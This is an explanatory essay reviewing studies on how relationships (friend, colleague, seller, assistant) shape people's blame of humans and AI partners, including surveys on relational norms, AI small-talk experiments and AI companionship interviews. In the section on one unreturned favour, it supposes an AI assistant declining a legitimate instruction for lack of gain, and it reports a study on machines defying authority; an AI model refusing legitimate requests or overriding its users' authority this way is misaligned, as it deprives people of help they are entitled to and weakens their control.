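*Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, by Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,716 Americans in total. Impartial beneficence is the principle that people should do as much good as they can for others, whatever their relationship to them. Participants who endorsed it more strongly expected more care, and expected it more evenly across close and distant relationships. Their blame for people who violated care norms followed the same pattern. An observer's moral outlook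 therefore affects how much a relationship matters to blame. Two people could agree that an AI companion ignored its user and still disagree about whether that was worse than a shopping program doing the same.

A relationship can also affect blame after an observer has decided that someone violated a norm. Some roles require particular abilities, so people in them have fewer excuses for an unintentional failure. A nurse who forgets a patient's allergy can't excuse herself by saying she has a poor memory, though a neighbour could. Kupfer et al. note that English law may similarly hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one.

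The same reason for an intentional failure can be acceptable in one relationship and count against whoever gives it in another. "There was nothing in it for me" is an ordinary explanation from a seller who declines to work for free, but from a friend it would be worse than giving no explanation.

Kupfer et al. review evidence that people judge the same wrongdoing less harshly when their own friend or relative commits it than when a stranger does, and more harshly when the victim is their relative. People also tend to approve of such partiality in others, except where a role calls for fairness, as when a professor has to choose between a relative and another student.

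It is less clear whether these ties change how much weight people give to states of mind. The best evidence is about group loyalty. When strong political partisans learned that someone had done harm by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less if the person belonged to the other side. Kupfer et al. expect people to be similarly generous about the intentions of friends and relatives, but say this still needs direct tests.

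If this is true, a close relationship could both increase and reduce a user's blame. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend would hold it to a friend's standard, so she would see it as a more serious failure if it ignored her. But she would also be more willing to believe that it couldn't help ignoring her. A colleague watching might apply the same standard without excusing the chatbot in the same way.

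Kupfer et al. attribute such variation to whether working out someone's intentions is worth the effort and the risk of error. People do it more when the answer is useful, for example when choosing whom to cooperate with. People whose partners are fixed by kinship or obligation gain less from knowing those partners' motives. By the same reasoning, motives should matter more to someone deciding whether to keep a companion app than to an office worker whose employer has already chosen the software. None of the studies they review appears to have been designed to test this for machines.

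### What people expect of an AI partner

Earp and colleagues give an example of a chatbot whose behaviour seems right or wrong depending on its role. A user says that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure if the chatbot's role is to screen people for mental health problems, but if its role is to teach mathematics, it may just be keeping to its subject.

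The example assumes that people apply human norms to machines in the same roles. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested this assumption in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction* by surveying 432 US adults. Participants imagined the world ten years in the future and considered seven relationships: close friends, romantic partners, fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, and customer and seller. Depending on the condition, the partners were two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each partner should or should not behave in line with each of the four functions.

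People applied only some human relationship norms to AI. They tended to resist care and mating norms for AI, even in roles such as friend and romantic partner, where they strongly endorsed those norms for humans. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher.

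Some expectations of humans and AIs were similar. Reinecke and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of ratings on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. For transaction between romantic partners, the difference between the human and AI versions was 0.15, meaning that the shares of participants below any given rating never differed by more than 15 percentage points. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though that doesn't prove that people expected the same of both.

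The survey measured expectations about an imagined future, not blame for an AI that had let someone down. The word "superintelligent" may also have affected the answers about authority, since people have more reason to keep control of a very powerful system than of a program that sorts reports.

With those limits, the results suggest how people might blame AI differently from humans. If people expect less care from an AI friend than from a human one, they would probably think it less wrong for the AI friend to ignore someone's need, and blame it less. If they think humans should keep authority, they would probably object when an AI refuses a person's request, even in a role where a human could refuse.

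Evidence on defiance doesn't fit this second prediction well. In Maninger and Shank's experiment, people were more likely to see nothing morally wrong when a machine defied authority than when a person did. Perhaps people want control over machines but don't think a machine does wrong by disobeying, much as a driver expects a car to start but doesn't think it immoral when it won't.

### An AI seller that makes small talk

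A machine can also depart from its role by being too friendly. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) tested how customers respond when an AI sales representative makes small talk, such as asking about their day. In three of the four experiments, they compared people who read or had a conversation that included small talk with different people whose conversation kept to business.

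| Experiment | What the researchers measured | With small talk | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (386 people) | Satisfaction | 4.91 | 5.79 |
| Second (387 people) | Satisfaction | 5.27 | 5.90 |
| Third (388 people) | Points given to the AI, out of 10 | 5.40 | 6.03 |

In the third experiment, participants earned ten points that they believed were worth money. They could then give any number of these points to the AI representative, and understood that their decision might influence how the technology developed. Participants gave slightly less to the friendlier representative. This effect was the smallest of the three, about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with about three-fifths in the first experiment.

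Participants found small talk from an AI unexpected and the conversation more awkward, and these reactions statistically accounted for much of the effect. The fourth experiment, with 403 people, compared small talk that was relevant to the purchase with small talk that wasn't. For example, a representative for a shop selling coffee machines might ask how the customer likes her coffee, or talk about the flu season. Average satisfaction was 4.92 when the small talk was relevant and 3.69 when it wasn't. Everyone in this comparison got small talk, so the result doesn't show that relevant small talk is better than none.

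The results fit the idea that people want an AI seller to stick to selling, but the experiments didn't measure whether customers thought a chatty program had done something wrong or deserved blame. Dharmaputri and colleagues measured whether the conversation differed from what customers thought would happen, whereas relational norms concern what people think should happen. A customer may find a program's chattiness unexpected and tiresome without thinking it violates a moral norm.

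The seller's role can't fully explain the awkwardness either, because earlier research that Dharmaputri and colleagues cite found that small talk from human staff has positive effects. Their own experiments had no human sellers, so we can't tell from them how much of the awkwardness came from the speaker being a machine.

### One unreturned favour in four roles

Suppose Nadia spends an evening correcting errors in an AI system's records, which lets it finish a job on time. A month later she urgently needs an hour of its help, and it doesn't help her. In one version, it can't return the favour because it has no record of it or no permission to act. In the other, it remembers the favour and could return it, but declines because it has nothing to gain.

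The system might be her friend, her colleague, a seller she deals with or her assistant. The next table combines the relational norms model with the path model to give predictions, not findings, for each role. Maninger and Shank measured judgements of a machine's ability and intention, and Reinecke and colleagues varied the relationship, but none of the studies described above varied ability, intention and relationship together.

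| Role | What Nadia can expect | Predicted blame if it lacks the ability | Predicted blame if it lacks the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Help when she needs it | Little, if it really can't help | High |
| Colleague | A fair balance of favours over time | Some, if it should have kept track | Moderate |
| Seller | Whatever the two sides agreed | Depends on the agreement, and falls mostly on the company | Much the same, unless it knowingly breaks an agreement |
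| Assistant | That it follows legitimate instructions | Little | Little for ingratitude, more for disobedience |

**As a friend**, the AI is subject to the care norm. It should help because Nadia needs help, whether or not she once did it a favour. Having no record of her evening's work is a poor excuse if it can see that she is in trouble. Having no permission to act is a much better one. If the AI could help but declines because it would gain nothing, it shows the lack of concern that the care norm forbids, so it should be blamed far more for lacking the motive to help than for lacking the ability.

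This prediction applies mainly to people who accept the AI as a friend. Those who resist care norms for AI, as many of Reinecke and colleagues' participants did, may see no violation in either version.

Even users who do accept it may find it hard to tell whether a companion has lost its memory or doesn't care, because the two can look the same. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots. One of the three main kinds of uncertainty they identified came from the platform's control and instability, since an update can change a companion's memory or personality without warning.

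If an update caused the failure, observers have reason to blame the AI's provider rather than the AI itself. Earp and colleagues compare the provider with parents who employ a nanny. Caring parents who could no longer afford her would try to prepare their child for her departure. A provider's role does not by itself involve such concern, but a provider that withdraws a companion may still be able to warn users. A user who had come to depend on the companion could reasonably blame the provider for failing to give a warning.

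**As a colleague**, the AI would probably be judged by a mixture of care and transaction norms. People don't usually keep exact accounts with colleagues, but they notice someone who takes favours and never returns them. Keeping rough track is part of the role, so a colleague who forgot Nadia's evening of work should get some blame. An AI colleague would have less excuse than a person with an ordinary memory if it stored every message, and more if it had no storage.

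A colleague who lacks the motive to return a favour should still draw more blame than one who lacks the ability, but the gap should be smaller than for a friend, because self-interest is less out of place at work. In Belmi and Pfeffer's experiment, people felt more obliged to return a work favour to someone who might be useful later. Observers who think this way may be disappointed, but not shocked, when a colleague considers what they stand to gain before returning a favour.

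**As a seller**, the AI owes Nadia whatever the shop agreed to. If the shop offers a credit to customers who correct its records, it owes her one. Why it failed to pay should matter less than in the other roles. As Kupfer et al. point out, contract law generally holds a party that breaks a contract liable regardless of intent. Ordinary blame may not follow the law, and people would probably be angrier about a deliberate refusal than about a software fault. But a customer who is owed money has little reason to accept such a fault as an excuse.

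If the shop never offered anything, Nadia's work was a gift, and most people would probably think the seller free to thank her and do no more. They wouldn't expect goodwill from it, so they probably wouldn't blame it much for having none. Participants in the checkout experiment by Giroux and colleagues expected to feel less guilty about not reporting a machine's mistake than a cashier's, but the experiment didn't test whether people also expect less from a machine in return.

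Either way, any agreement is really with the company, so blame should fall mainly on the company.

**As an assistant**, the AI has a role much like an employee's, and the 2021 ratings of the boss-employee relationship were high for hierarchy and low for care. If Nadia has authority to instruct it, it should help her because she asked, and her earlier favour is irrelevant. It may even be wrong for an assistant to favour someone who has been kind to it if others have more urgent work. Few people would then blame it for ingratitude.

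Nadia's colleagues might blame the assistant for disobedience. If it can't do what she asks, it has a fault that someone should repair. But if it understands a legitimate instruction and declines because it would gain nothing, it has put its own judgement above hers, which conflicts with people's wish to keep authority over AI. If Nadia has no authority over the assistant, she is only making a request, and her colleagues may think it was right to refuse. The prediction for this role is the least certain because people disagreed so widely about reciprocity between boss and employee.

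An experiment could test these predictions by describing the same failure in all four roles, with either a human or an AI partner, and varying whether the partner couldn't help or didn't want to. Participants would need to rate separately what the partner should have done, how wrong the failure was and how much blame the partner deserves. People should blame a partner more for not wanting to help than for being unable to, and the main prediction is that this difference will be largest for a friend, smaller for a colleague and smallest for a seller that never promised anything. If the difference were the same in every role, the relationship would affect what people expect but not how much they care about motives.

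### When the role is unclear

The roles are harder to separate in everyday use than in an experiment. Of the 25 people Zhang and Xie interviewed, most described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic, yet 17 used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The researchers also found that people were unsure how legitimate such relationships were and where their boundaries lay. One user may therefore hold a chatbot to the care norm while another user of the same product expects only accurate answers. If the chatbot forgets a long conversation, the first user may feel abandoned and the second mildly inconvenienced.

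Some of Zhang and Xie's participants dealt with uncertainty by adjusting their expectations, and others by withdrawing. A user who stops expecting a companion to remember her will blame it less the next time it forgets. She would then be holding it to a weaker norm, so her blaming it less wouldn't show that she had found an excuse for it.

Providers influence which role people have in mind. Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for those that offer AI friends or partners. If a provider often reminds users that the AI's warmth depends on programming and payment, users may be disappointed that it doesn't care about them. If the provider plays down this dependence, users may trust the AI too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. Playing it down should also raise the standard by which users judge the AI's failures. If a company advertises the AI as a loyal friend, customers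 have good reason to complain when it seems disloyal, even if the terms of service describe a software subscription.
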